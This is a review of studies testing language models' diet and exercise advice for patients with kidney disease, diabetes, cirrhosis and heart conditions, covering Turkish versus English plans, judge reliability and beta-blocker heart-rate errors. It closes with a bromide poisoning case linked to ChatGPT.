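| Trendyol-LLM-7B | 27 / 26 | 0 / 0 | 60.5 / 65.8 | 11.8 / 30.3 |

The share of the checklist a model covers is a poor guide to the safety of its plans. In English, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro covered almost the same share, but DeepSeek's plans contained clinical hazards more than five times as often. GPT-6.1 Sol's 76 English plans contained no hazards, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 4%.

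Overall coverage also obscured how well plans handled conflicting guidelines. Averaged over all nine models in English, coverage was 71% for patients with either one condition or two conflicting conditions, and 72% for those with three. Checklists for two conflicting conditions averaged about 20 points, and each conflict item was worth at most two, so a plan could get the central decision wrong and still cover 90% of its checklist.

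The models did worst on the items about conflicts between diets, fully satisfying 48% of them, compared with 52% of the items on what to include and 94% of those on what to avoid. They seldom recommended a forbidden food, and more often left something out or gave a wrong number. The conflicts added little difficulty for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, whose conflict score in English was only two points below its coverage score for the same plans.

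Kidney disease was the greater problem. Of the 135 flagged plans from the six stronger models, 97 were for patients with kidney disease, who made up only 24 of the 76 cases. About one in three plans for these patients was flagged (97 of 288), compared with one in 16 for everyone else (38 of 624). Nearly all the missed targets were in kidney cases too. Missed targets usually do harm slowly, through malnutrition or faster loss of kidney function, whereas bad potassium advice can injure someone within days.

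### How reliable the safety flags are

The judges agreed well on checklist items but poorly on whether a plan contained a safety-critical error. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance, was 0.79 for checklist items and 0.33 for safety-critical errors. The judges were unanimous about whether there was such an error for 45% of the plans. Separating the two kinds of safety flag raised agreement only slightly, to an alpha of 0.43 for clinical hazards and 0.34 for missed targets.

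To judge safety, judges must decide how bad an error would be for a particular patient, which is less clear-cut than checking whether a plan contains a listed item. They could reasonably differ, as the 1,500 kcal plan shows. Requiring a majority removes some of the noise, and the dietitian's check is somewhat reassuring. She found a safety-critical error in eight of her 24 plans, and the panel had flagged all eight, plus one whose problem she considered minor. With only eight such plans, the panel's true detection rate could be as low as 63%. Her sample also included plans from all nine models, so some of the eight may have contained the weak models' more obvious mistakes.

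The voting rule also favoured some models slightly. Plans from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were flagged if two of three judges agreed, while those from Claude, Llama and the two Turkish models needed three votes out of four. If each judge independently flagged 20% of plans, the first rule would flag about 10% and the second about 3%. Real judges tend to notice the same errors, so the advantage was probably smaller. The rule cannot explain the poor results of Llama and the Turkish models, which it helped, but it makes a small difference between Claude and GPT hard to interpret.

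Göz and colleagues cite a study by Draelos and colleagues in which physicians rated 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. The unsafe answers included advice to eat more potassium that ignored kidney disease. The clinical hazard rates for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in English, 0% to 12%, are similar, though the comparison is rough.

### Turkish and English

Earlier studies suggested that AI models give worse health advice in languages other than English. GPT-3.5 gave less complete answers in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English, and experts gave low ratings to GPT-4's nutrition advice in Kazakh. In the new test, Turkish plans covered 2 percentage points less of the checklist on average than English plans (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8). Coverage fell by 13 points for Cosmos-8B and by 6 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but the gap was not statistically significant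 for any of the other seven models.

Using Turkish lowered coverage by a further 2.8 points for patients whose conditions called for conflicting diets, or about one more double-weight item missed in every four plans. This may be because combining conflicting advice is harder in a less familiar language than recalling a single fact, but the study did not test this.

Safety flags were also more common in Turkish plans (36.4%) than in English ones (27.8%). Seven models had more flags in Turkish, and none had fewer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had hazards in about 9 of its 76 English plans and 17 of its Turkish ones, with the same coverage in both languages. For most models the increase could be due to chance, but the consistent direction is a reason not to rely on English tests alone.

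Developers had adapted Cosmos-8B and Trendyol-LLM-7B for Turkish, but these models gave the worst advice even on local food. The judges scored each Turkish plan from 1 to 5 on how well its foods, portions, meals and substitutes suited Türkiye. The two adapted models averaged 2.9 and 2.3, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models averaged at least 4.9. The adapted models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they probably lacked the general ability to plan a complicated diet. The request also stated that the patient lived in Türkiye, and without that detail the larger models might have suggested more Western food.

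### What happens when someone adds up the food

The judges graded what each plan stated, but nobody calculated the nutrient content of the menus, so a plan could give a correct protein target and then list meals that missed it. Other researchers have checked menus with nutrition software and found much less encouraging results.

In *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026) asked six versions of ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 to plan three days of meals for people with type 2 diabetes, at 1,800 kcal a day. They entered the foods into nutrition software and compared the totals with a dietitian's menu. The AI menus averaged 208 kcal less than the dietitian's. Claude's averaged 1,973 kcal and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 1,413. Two dietitians rated how well each plan followed guidelines, giving Claude's 9 and 8 out of 10 and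 each Gemini plan 3 or 4.

Some of the study's criticisms are too harsh. It describes most of the menus as too low in fibre, but they averaged between 25 and 47 g a day, and the guideline figure of 14 g per 1,000 kcal comes to about 25 g. The menus seem low in fibre mainly when compared with the dietitian's, which contained 41 g. The study also criticises the menus for containing less carbohydrate than its 45–60% target range, although the American Diabetes Association sets no ideal percentage.

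The protein figures are more worrying for patients with a second disease. The menus averaged 78 to 112 g a day, which many people with diabetes could eat safely, but the woman with kidney disease should have no more than 53 g. The request contained nothing about kidneys, and none of the models' replies included questions about the patient.

Newer models can miss energy targets too. In May 2026, Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, used free accounts to ask ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot for 35-day plans for healthy young adults. Across the three models and three energy targets, the menus typically fell short by 284 to 546 kcal a day. Some left out cooking fat, which may explain part of the shortfall. If GPT-6 Luna's menu for the woman with kidney disease had fallen short by as much as the average menu in the diabetes study,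 she would have eaten about 1,300 kcal a day, or 19 kcal per kilogram of body weight.

Potassium is harder still, because people cannot see or taste how much of it food contains. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* (Shi, Hamdan and colleagues, 2026) tested four early-2025 models on planning meals for 50 invented dialysis patients with exact daily limits. By the models' own figures, 96% to 100% of the plans from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini met the potassium limit. But the stated potassium was within 10% of the value calculated from government food databases in only 8% to 40% of those plans. On average, all four models underestimated potassium and phosphorus.

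A patient who trusted those totals could eat far more potassium than planned while believing she was within her limit. The newer models in the conflict study may do better, especially if they can use a food database and a calculator. Their high scores show only that they can state the right targets, because no one has yet analysed their menus.

### Protein advice in cirrhosis

Chatbots' diet plans for cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, received near-perfect scores in another test but had one serious weakness. In *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen in May 2026 to write plans for 36 invented patients with the disease. Three clinicians scored each plan on seven items without knowing which chatbot had written it. ChatGPT averaged 7.00,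 Claude 6.97, DeepSeek 6.94 and Qwen 6.44.

Almost all the errors concerned patients who had recovered from hepatic encephalopathy, a state of confusion that develops when a failing liver no longer clears toxins such as ammonia from the blood. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, so doctors once told these patients to eat less protein. Current guidelines recommend 1.2 to 1.5 g of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, because muscle also removes ammonia and patients who eat too little protein lose muscle. None of Qwen's 12 plans for these patients warned against routine protein restriction, and only four gave an adequate target. The clinicians judged eight of the 12 plans potentially harmful. Qwen may have learned the outdated advice from older medical writing, where it is common.

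These plans did well on the other five items, including small, frequent meals and a late-evening snack, so they would have looked thorough and competent to a patient. The clinicians agreed on potential harm much more than the AI judges in the conflict study did, scoring 0.75 on kappa, a similar measure of agreement. Their task was easier because they worked from written definitions of harm and 10 of the 11 harmful plans contained the same kind of protein error.

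Guidelines conflict for patients with both cirrhosis and kidney disease, recommending at least 1.2 g of protein per kilogram for the liver and at most 0.8 g for the kidneys. Neither study included such a patient.

### Why the scores differ so much between studies

Part of the difference arises because models have improved. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in late 2024, was tested on the same cases as the 2026 models, with the same checklists and judges. It covered half of the checklist in English and resolved 5% of the conflicts, while GPT-6.1 Sol covered 90% and resolved 89%. Studies of older models are therefore weak evidence about the errors that current models make. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* describes an early test in which the best chatbots classified foods by potassium content with 81% accuracy. Classifying foods is much simpler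 than planning a day's meals.

The age of the model does not explain everything, since GPT-5.5 was recent when Dobrowolski tested it and its menus still fell short. Studies that calculate what the food contains find errors that a checklist of stated targets cannot detect. The request also matters. Karakas and colleagues gave the models a disease and a calorie target, while Göz and colleagues gave them diagnoses, drugs, blood results and body measurements and told them to consider everything together. Liu and colleagues asked specifically about protein, meal frequency and eating pattern, which were among the topics they graded.

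Such complete cases probably make every model look better than it would in practice. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* (Kulu, Süzen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of fuller information directly. Three chatbots planned diets for invented patients with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Each chatbot received every case twice, once with basic details and once with exact targets and dietary requirements. Dietitians who did not know which request had produced each plan rated the plans from the fuller requests higher. Those requests were also better organised, so the extra facts may not explain the whole difference. Even so, 36 of the 48 plans supplied less phenylalanine than prescribed, and too little is also harmful because the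 body needs some of it.

*Med-Diet* used 79 real cases instead of invented ones. Its developers gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 clinical dietary guidelines. Experts who did not know the source of each plan rated the resulting plans 4.09 on average, compared with 3.60 for plans from DeepSeek-R1 alone. This suggests that access to guidelines improves the written plans.

A more realistic test would give the model only what a patient might type. The 46-year-old woman might write that she wants to lose weight, takes a tablet for blood pressure and has been told that her kidneys are "a bit weak". A good answer would first ask for the name of the tablet and her latest kidney and potassium results. A model could not have gained by asking such questions in the studies of conflicting diets, diabetes and cirrhosis, because each study allowed it only one reply.

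## Exercise plans for people with high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease

Language models can write exercise prescriptions that look complete, with sessions, sets, rest days and warnings. In *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 write 45 plans for invented patients with complicated health problems. Three specialists rated the plans fairly safe, with average scores of 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, but hardly agreed on which plans were better. In other tests, language models attached warnings to almost every plan, but some of those plans gave no usable instruction on how hard to train, and one recommended high-intensity training to a man whose diabetes had damaged his eyes.

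### When exercise can cause harm

Most people with these conditions should exercise. In people with type 2 diabetes, regular aerobic exercise lowers HbA1c by at least 0.5 percentage points, and adding strength training lowers it further, according to AAFP's *Physical Activity in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a summary of American College of Sports Medicine (ACSM) guidance for family doctors. A good plan has to exclude the few exercises that are dangerous for a particular patient without discouraging the rest.

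Insulin treatment is the most common complication in planning exercise for these patients. Working muscles take up glucose without needing much insulin. In a healthy person the pancreas responds by releasing less insulin, but an injected dose keeps acting, so blood sugar can fall quickly. It can fall again overnight while the muscles refill their glycogen stores. The Indian Health Service's *Diabetes Standards of Care and Resources for Clinicians and Educators* gives 90 to 250 mg/dL (5.0 to 13.9 mmol/L) as the best range before exercise, and advises patients to check their glucose before and after. Above that range, someone who is short of insulin should test for ketones first, because exercise can make ketoacidosis worse. Short, intense exercise can also raise glucose briefly, because adrenaline makes the liver release more. A patient who takes extra insulin to correct that rise may become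 hypoglycaemic a few hours later.

Training lowers blood pressure, so ordinary high blood pressure is a reason to exercise, but a very high resting pressure needs treatment first. American Heart Association guidance on strength training sets the limit at 180/110 mmHg, while American College of Sports Medicine guidance on exercise testing uses 200/110. Lifting a weight raises the pressure further, especially if the person holds their breath, so a plan should include the instruction to breathe out while lifting.

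Heart disease also has to be stable before someone starts an exercise programme. People with chest pain at rest, worsening heart failure, an uncontrolled abnormal rhythm or a severely narrowed aortic valve that causes symptoms should wait until a doctor has treated the problem. Once they are stable, many benefit from supervised training. Diabetes makes unstable disease harder to notice, because nerve damage can dull the chest pain that normally warns someone to stop.

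In proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form of diabetic eye disease, fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina. Straining or vigorous exercise can damage them, so patients should see an eye specialist before attempting either. Gentler exercise is usually possible. Loss of feeling in the feet doesn't rule out walking, but the American Diabetes Association, in *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes*, advises patients with this loss to wear proper footwear and examine their feet daily. It says anyone with an open sore should do only exercise that keeps weight off the feet.

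### Heart-rate targets on a beta-blocker

Many people with high blood pressure or heart disease take a beta-blocker, which reduces the effect of adrenaline on the heart. The drug lowers both the resting pulse and the fastest rate the heart can reach. A target heart rate calculated from age can therefore be much too high for people who take one.

Suppose a 60-year-old man on a beta-blocker has a resting pulse of 58. In an exercise test, taken after his usual dose, his heart rate peaks at 125. A common definition of moderate exercise is 64–76% of maximum heart rate. With the maximum estimated as 220 minus age, the calculation is:

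220 − 60 = 160 beats a minute

0.64 × 160 = 102, and 0.76 × 160 = 122

Using 40–59% of his measured heart rate reserve instead gives:

125 − 58 = 67 beats a minute in reserve

58 + (0.40 × 67) = 85, and 58 + (0.59 × 67) = 98

The two ranges do not overlap. At 102 he would already be using about 66% of his reserve, which counts as vigorous exercise, and at 122 he would be using about 95%, close to his limit. The error comes almost entirely from the estimated maximum, as the four possible combinations show:

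| Method | With the estimated maximum (160) | With the measured peak (125) |
|---|---|---|
| 64–76% of maximum | 102–122 | 80–95 |
| 40–59% of reserve | 99–118 | 85–98 |

A language model that switched to the more sophisticated reserve method but kept the age formula would therefore still be wrong by about 14 to 20 beats a minute. The woman in the first section had a target of 106 to 123, also based on 220 minus age. If her doctor added a beta-blocker, that target would probably become too high, and she would find no warning of this in an old exercise plan.

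This matters most for someone with narrowed heart arteries. If an exercise test shows that the heart runs short of blood at a certain rate, clinicians usually keep the target at least 10 beats per minute below that rate. If this man's heart ran short of blood at 100 beats per minute, his upper limit would be 90, more than 30 below the top of the formula's range.

Without an exercise test, perceived effort is a safer guide than pulse. The Indian Health Service describes moderate exercise as a level at which a person can talk but not sing, or 5 to 6 on an effort scale from 0 to 10. A plan has to name the scale, because on another common one, which runs from 6 to 20, 6 means no effort and moderate exercise is 12 to 13. Patients who take insulin and a beta-blocker should also check their glucose, since the beta-blocker can hide the warning signs of hypoglycaemia.

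### What experts thought of Gemini's plans

Choi and colleagues invented three patients: a 55-year-old man with type 2 diabetes, obesity and mild nerve damage, a 70-year-old woman with knee arthritis and a previous fall, and a 60-year-old man recovering from surgery for colon cancer. None had high blood pressure or heart disease, so the study is most relevant to diabetes.

In November 2025, the researchers asked Gemini for plans in three ways. The first request gave only basic information. The second included instructions to follow exercise guidelines and consider contraindications, meaning reasons to avoid a particular exercise. The third also required a fixed format, with separate boxes for safety and personalisation. Gemini answered each request five times for each patient. Three experts with doctorates in sports medicine or clinical exercise science scored the plans on ten items, each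 from 1 to 5. They knew that an AI had written the plans, but not which request had produced them.

| Average score out of 5 | Basic request | With guidelines | With a fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3.69 | 4.07 | 3.69 |
| Fit with guidelines | 3.80 | 4.16 | 3.98 |
| Feasibility | 3.71 | 3.78 | 3.60 |
| Personalisation | 3.38 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| All items, man with diabetes | 3.33 | 3.63 | 3.91 |
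| All items, woman with arthritis | 3.61 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| All items, man after cancer surgery | 3.52 | 3.67 | 3.23 |

The last row is recalculated from the three experts' individual scores. The paper's own averages for that patient (3.65, 3.77 and 3.37) do not match those scores.

Adding guidelines to the request raised the safety score by 0.38 points, but adding the fixed format removed the gain. The researchers ran no statistical tests on these differences. The request with guidelines also indicated what the experts would look for, and Choi and colleagues think this made the plans easier to grade without improving the model's judgement. A clinic could still use such a request at no cost, but few patients would think to write one.

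An average safety score of 4 can hide a dangerous plan. If 14 of 15 plans scored 4.2 and one scored 1, the average would still be about 4. The paper does not report how many plans contained advice that could injure the patient. It also included no plans written by humans, so we cannot tell whether a physiotherapist's would have scored higher.

### Why three experts could disagree so much

The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when one rater's score barely predicts another's. The coefficient was 0.139 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.48) for the average of three experts' overall scores. A patient's plan normally has one reviewer at most, and the reliability of a single expert's score would be only about 0.05 by the standard conversion.

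Choi and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to one expert who marked more harshly. That expert gave the lowest scores for most plans, but not all. For the woman with arthritis, this expert gave the fixed-format plans 2.96, while the other two gave them 4.20 and 4.12. For the man with diabetes, the same expert gave the fixed-format plans 4.34, the highest score in that group. The experts' comments suggest that some gave priority to strictly avoiding risk, while others wanted a practical plan that became harder over time.

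The plans may also have been too similar in quality to rank. The coefficient compares differences between plans with differences between raters, so it falls when the plans are about equally good, even if the raters are careful. Each expert's scores on the ten items were closely correlated, which the researchers interpret as consistent judgement. It could equally mean that experts who liked a plan scored it higher on every item.

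The experts agreed slightly more on safety (0.20) than overall, but agreement was still very low. Clinicians who review an AI coach's plans in advance would first need to agree on what makes a plan unacceptable. Otherwise, whether a patient receives a plan could depend on which clinician checks it.

### High-intensity training for a man with damaged eyes

A smaller study, *ChatGPT-4o-Generated Exercise Plans for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Akrimi, Schwensfeier and colleagues, 2025), describes the dangerous advice. In September 2024, the researchers asked the free version of ChatGPT for nine plans, using three requests for each of three invented patients. The most vulnerable patient was an inactive 65-year-old man who took insulin and had proliferative retinopathy and feet at risk of ulcers.

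ChatGPT recommended high-intensity training to this man when given the basic request, even though that request included his eye disease. His plan's mark for avoiding contraindications improved to middling when the request told the model to consider them, and to good with the most detailed request. The model therefore seems to have been able to account for his contraindications, but it did not do so until told to.

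High-intensity training is reasonable for many people with diabetes, which may be why the model suggested it. The Indian Health Service considers supervised high-intensity intervals generally better than moderate exercise for patients who have medical clearance. The advice was dangerous for this man because of one detail in his medical history.

Eight of the nine plans did poorly at advising patients to have a medical check-up before training. The exception was a plan for the healthiest patient, a 35-year-old woman with no complications. Some plans omitted glucose checks for a man on insulin, and some did not warn a woman with high blood pressure against holding her breath during strength exercises. The man's plans also lacked balance training, which the American Diabetes Association recommends for older adults.

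The raters agreed much more closely here, with a coefficient of 0.76. But they worked in the same research group, had written the criteria together and used only three grades, so outside experts might not have given the same grades.

### Asking for the same plan 20 times

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two patients who type the same request can receive different plans. Lee (2026), in *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, measured this variation by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash each of six cases 20 times. One case was a 68-year-old woman with obesity who took drugs for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes and had dizziness and mild breathlessness on exertion.

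The plans for each case were similar in wording and topic. Lee used software that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, scoring identical ones as 1. The average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.94. But this method can miss a change in a single figure. Lee notes that it might not detect a rise from 50% to 70% of maximum heart rate.

The exercise doses varied more. All 20 plans for the 68-year-old woman started with low-intensity aerobic exercise, a cautious choice for someone inactive and dizzy. But only half followed the most common weekly schedule, and five gave no usable intensity for strength training, which Lee had asked for as a percentage of the heaviest weight the woman could lift once. Without that percentage or an effort rating, she would have to guess how much to lift.

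Exercise classed as "low" intensity is also not always gentle. Lee counted aerobic exercise as low-intensity if it stayed below 64% of maximum heart rate. For the 60-year-old man on a beta-blocker, the age formula would put that limit at 102 beats a minute, above the top of his true moderate range.

All 120 plans included contraindications, precautions, symptoms to watch for and risk warnings. The 68-year-old woman's plans averaged 61 sentences of safety advice, more than twice as many as the plans for healthy adults. This advice may well include everything she needs, but she could easily miss the few sentences that apply to her dizziness or her drugs.

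Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, then repeated the test with three models. This time Lee set randomness as low as possible, so each model would nearly always choose its most likely next word. The "patients" in the table are the four cases with a medical condition.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different texts among 120 plans | 120 | 84 | 33 |
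| Average similarity | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.950 |
| Most common session length for patients (minutes) | 15–20 | 20–30 | 10–20 |
| Patients' plans with no usable strength intensity | 0% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Average number of safety topics covered, out of four | 3.93 | 3.97 | 3.99 |

Changing the model could therefore change the amount of exercise in a plan. At three sessions a week, the most common session lengths give a total of 45–60 minutes a week with GPT-4.1 and 60–90 minutes with Claude. Either amount could suit an inactive person's first month, but both are well below the 150 minutes a week that most adults with diabetes should eventually reach.

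Reducing the randomness of Gemini's output made its main fault worse. For the 68-year-old woman, 17 of its 20 plans gave no usable intensity for strength exercise, compared with five of 20 in the earlier test. Gemini produced only five different texts for her case, so most of these failures were duplicates. A service that used this setting would give nearly the same incomplete plan to everyone who sent that request. A developer could at least find and fix such a frequent fault, but a quick test might miss one that appears in a quarter of plans.

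The evidence does not support Lee's conclusion that GPT-4.1's combination of varied wording and stable meaning is best suited to clinical use, because a model can repeat the same mistake in different words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified all the plans, including its own, and no expert checked its classifications. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old by late 2026, so newer models may not have the same faults.

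Gemini scored highest for covering safety topics but omitted the strength-training dose from a third of its patients' plans, which is the most useful warning for anyone designing a test. Specific questions work better than a count of warnings. Lee describes a pilot by Lai and colleagues in which raters answered yes-or-no questions based on ACSM guidelines. Their agreement reached 0.83, and they took 63% less time than with ordinary rating scales.

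### Safety flaws in 14 of 24 studies

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The AI recommendation paradox*, reviewed 24 studies of exercise advice from language models, published up to June 2025, and found safety flaws in 14 of them (58%). They called advice unsafe if it did any of the following:

- recommended something absolutely contraindicated for that group of patients;
- promoted a hazardous technique without a warning;
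- left out necessary screening before exercise.

By this definition, failing to recommend a check-up counts the same as recommending heavy deadlifts to someone with a damaged spinal disc, another error the review mentions. The 58% is also a share of studies, so it doesn't measure how likely a chatbot is to give a patient unsafe advice. One bad plan could put a study among the 14, and some of the 24 studies, such as interviews about what adults with severe obesity would want from a future AI coach, evaluated no exercise plans.

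The models were already old when the review appeared in March 2026. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and a few used early versions of Gemini. He et al. argue that language models imitate text and cannot reason about a patient's risks, but in the diet study by Göz et al., newer models did far better than a 2024 model. Nobody appears to have compared old and new models on the same exercise cases.

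Some of the flawed advice was too cautious. *Comprehensiveness, Accuracy, and Readability of Exercise Recommendations Provided by an AI-Based Chatbot* (Zaleski et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's advice for 26 groups of patients with ACSM guidance. ChatGPT covered only 41% of the content, and the review reports that 53% of its inaccuracies involved recommending medical clearance too often. Akrimi and colleagues found too few recommendations for clearance, but they thought that everyone over 40 should have a check-up, so the same answer could pass one test and fail the other. Needless clearance can also do harm, since a patient who can't get an appointment may not start exercising.

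In one study from the review, Xu and colleagues had 24 experts compare GPT-4's plans for people with high blood pressure and other conditions with those of an existing health-promotion system. GPT-4 did better on most measures, but its plan for a patient with a movement disorder carried greater health risks. In another study, Haag and colleagues asked GPT-4, healthcare professionals and laypeople to write short activity suggestions for invented heart patients at particular moments in the day. GPT-4's suggestions received the best ratings. However, no real patient tried the suggestions, and choosing a good moment for a walk is easier than setting a safe intensity for months of training.

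The review also covers trials in which people followed AI-written plans. According to its abstract, AI plans were inferior to human experts' plans in five of six comparisons, but its results table contains only three such comparisons, and the AI plans did worse in all three. The participants were healthy young people, and in one trial a personal trainer supervised the human-planned group in person, which could account for much of the difference.

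He et al. propose sorting users by risk. Healthy adults without symptoms could use a chatbot for general ideas. People with controlled high blood pressure or diabetes could use an AI-written plan only after a qualified professional had approved it. People with unstable disease, a heart attack in the past three months or a retina at risk of detachment should not use general chatbots for exercise advice. The scheme is cautious and easy to apply, but it relies on people knowing their diagnoses, and nobody has tested whether it prevents injuries.

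### Plans checked against rules

In November 2026, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, described a system called FITTER that builds explicit safety rules around a language model. It works in stages:

1. Software combines a patient's diagnoses, drugs, symptoms and physical limitations with activity data from a wearable device.
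2. Fixed checks, a database of drug precautions and a language model identify risks and turn them into limits, such as "no vigorous exercise" or "no activities with a high risk of falling".
3. The model chooses the type of exercise, then its frequency, intensity and duration, weekly amount and rate of progression. At each step it receives relevant passages from four sets of guidance and all its earlier choices.
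4. Ordinary software checks the finished plan against the limits, corrects any violation and recalculates the figures that depend on it.

The researchers tested FITTER on the records of 300 people with cancer and 100 who had had a stroke. They compared it with five other methods of prompting the same small, 9-billion-parameter model. A separate language model found no violations of the safety limits in 98.5% of FITTER's plans, compared with 75.8% to 85.8% for the other methods.

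Much of that advantage came from the design of the test. The safety checklist was the same list of limits that FITTER had used to correct its own plans, and the other five methods did not receive it. When the researchers removed FITTER's final correction stage, the share of cancer patients' plans without a violation fell from 99% to 62%, even though the model was still given the limits. This is good evidence for enforcing limits with ordinary software instead of relying on a small model to follow them.

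Clinicians rated the FITTER plans less favourably, judging 51 of 80 free of safety concerns, 27 partly so and two unsafe. They would have used 37 as written and 35 with changes, and they rejected eight. Their comments mentioned missing strength exercises, a stationary bicycle the patient did not have, and a risk of falls from the painkiller fentanyl. Only one clinician reviewed each plan, and agreement was low in Choi and colleagues' study, so these numbers are best treated as approximate.

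FITTER was clearly better than simple prompting at following rules. It is unknown whether its plans are safer for patients, because the clinicians reviewed no plans from the other five methods and no patient followed a plan. Li and colleagues did not test a larger model, which might have made fewer of the mistakes that the software had to correct.

The system is also incomplete for these patients. Its drug database covers seven kinds of risk, including heart damage, falls and bleeding, but not hypoglycaemia or a slowed pulse. FITTER mostly sets intensity by effort and the talk test, which would help the man on a beta-blocker. If he also took insulin, the drug database would not prompt a glucose check before his walk, so the language model would have to add one.

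## A bromide poisoning after a man consulted ChatGPT about salt

Most of the dangerous advice described so far appeared in plans for invented patients, but in this case a real man was poisoned. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, roughly 230 times the upper limit of normal (7.3 mg/L). His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

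### From table salt to a psychiatric ward

The man had no history of medical or psychiatric illness. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt.

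He went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He told the staff that he took no medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal. The first clue was a high chloride reading of 126 mmol/L (normal range 98 to 108). Doctors can check such a reading with the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate:

141 − 126 − 36 = −21

The gap is normally positive, because blood also contains negative ions that the formula leaves out. A result this far below zero suggested that the chloride reading was wrong. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) explains that bromide reacts more strongly than chloride with most laboratory reagents, so a standard test can register it as a large excess of chloride. The doctors consulted poison control and ruled out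 two other causes, which left bromide as the most likely cause.

Within a day of admission the man was hallucinating and tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily and gave him fluids and an antipsychotic drug. He could not tell them about the sodium bromide until he began to improve. He also described recent acne, tiredness, poor sleep, slight unsteadiness and thirst, all of which fit bromide poisoning. He stopped the antipsychotic before leaving hospital and was still well two weeks later.

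### How bromide builds up

Bromide resembles chloride closely enough to enter nerve cells through the same channels, where it strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that reduces their activity (Gouveia, Mandigers and Cherubini, *Bromide*, 2024). This made it the first effective epilepsy drug in the 19th century, and vets still give it to dogs. Too much bromide disturbs mood, thinking and coordination. It was once common in over-the-counter sedatives and may have caused up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. US regulators removed it from these medicines between 1975 and 1989.

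The body clears bromide slowly, with a half-life of about 12 days in humans (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025, *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*). With daily use, the level reaches half its eventual peak after 12 days and over four-fifths after a month. A person could therefore feel fine for the first week and take that as proof that the new salt was safe.

Removing chloride made the man's experiment more dangerous. The kidneys filter chloride and bromide out of the blood and then reabsorb most of both. The two compete for reabsorption, so people lose bromide more slowly when they eat less salt. In one experiment with dogs, bromide's half-life fell from 69 days to 24 as the researchers added salt to the food. Bennekou and colleagues also describe an epileptic dog that became unsteady and kept falling after its owner switched to a food with 53% less chloride,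 although its bromide dose had not changed. The standard treatment for people with bromide poisoning is intravenous salt water, which supplies chloride.

Eichenberger and colleagues do not report how much he ate, but studies of volunteers allow a rough estimate. They cleared the bromide from about 17 to 26 mL of body fluid per kilogram of body weight a day. If the man's level had stopped rising, his daily intake would have been:

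1,700 mg/L × 0.017 L/kg = 29 mg/kg, and 1,700 mg/L × 0.026 L/kg = 44 mg/kg

For a man weighing 70 kg, that is 2.6 to 4.0 g of sodium bromide a day, which contains about 70 to 110 times the 0.4 mg/kg of bromide a day that Bennekou and colleagues consider tolerable. It is less than the roughly 6 g of table salt that would supply the recommended American limit of 2,300 mg of sodium, so he could have reached a toxic level by seasoning his food quite lightly. His intake may have been lower still, since his diet slowed his clearance of bromide.

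### What the doctors knew and what they inferred

| Point | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoned him | Blood level, symptoms, and recovery as treatment removed it | Very strong |
| He ate sodium bromide for three months | His own account, which fits the blood level | Strong |
| ChatGPT named bromide as a replacement for chloride | His own account, and a similar answer when the doctors asked | Fairly strong |
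| He used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | The dates of his experiment | Likely |
| ChatGPT told him to eat it | None beyond his account of a general swap | Unknown |

News reports often treat the last point as fact. Al-Sibai, in *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself*, writes that ChatGPT advised the man to replace table salt with sodium bromide. Eichenberger and colleagues write more carefully that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". He may have asked about his diet and received a dangerous answer, asked a general chemistry question and applied the answer to food himself, or ignored a warning.

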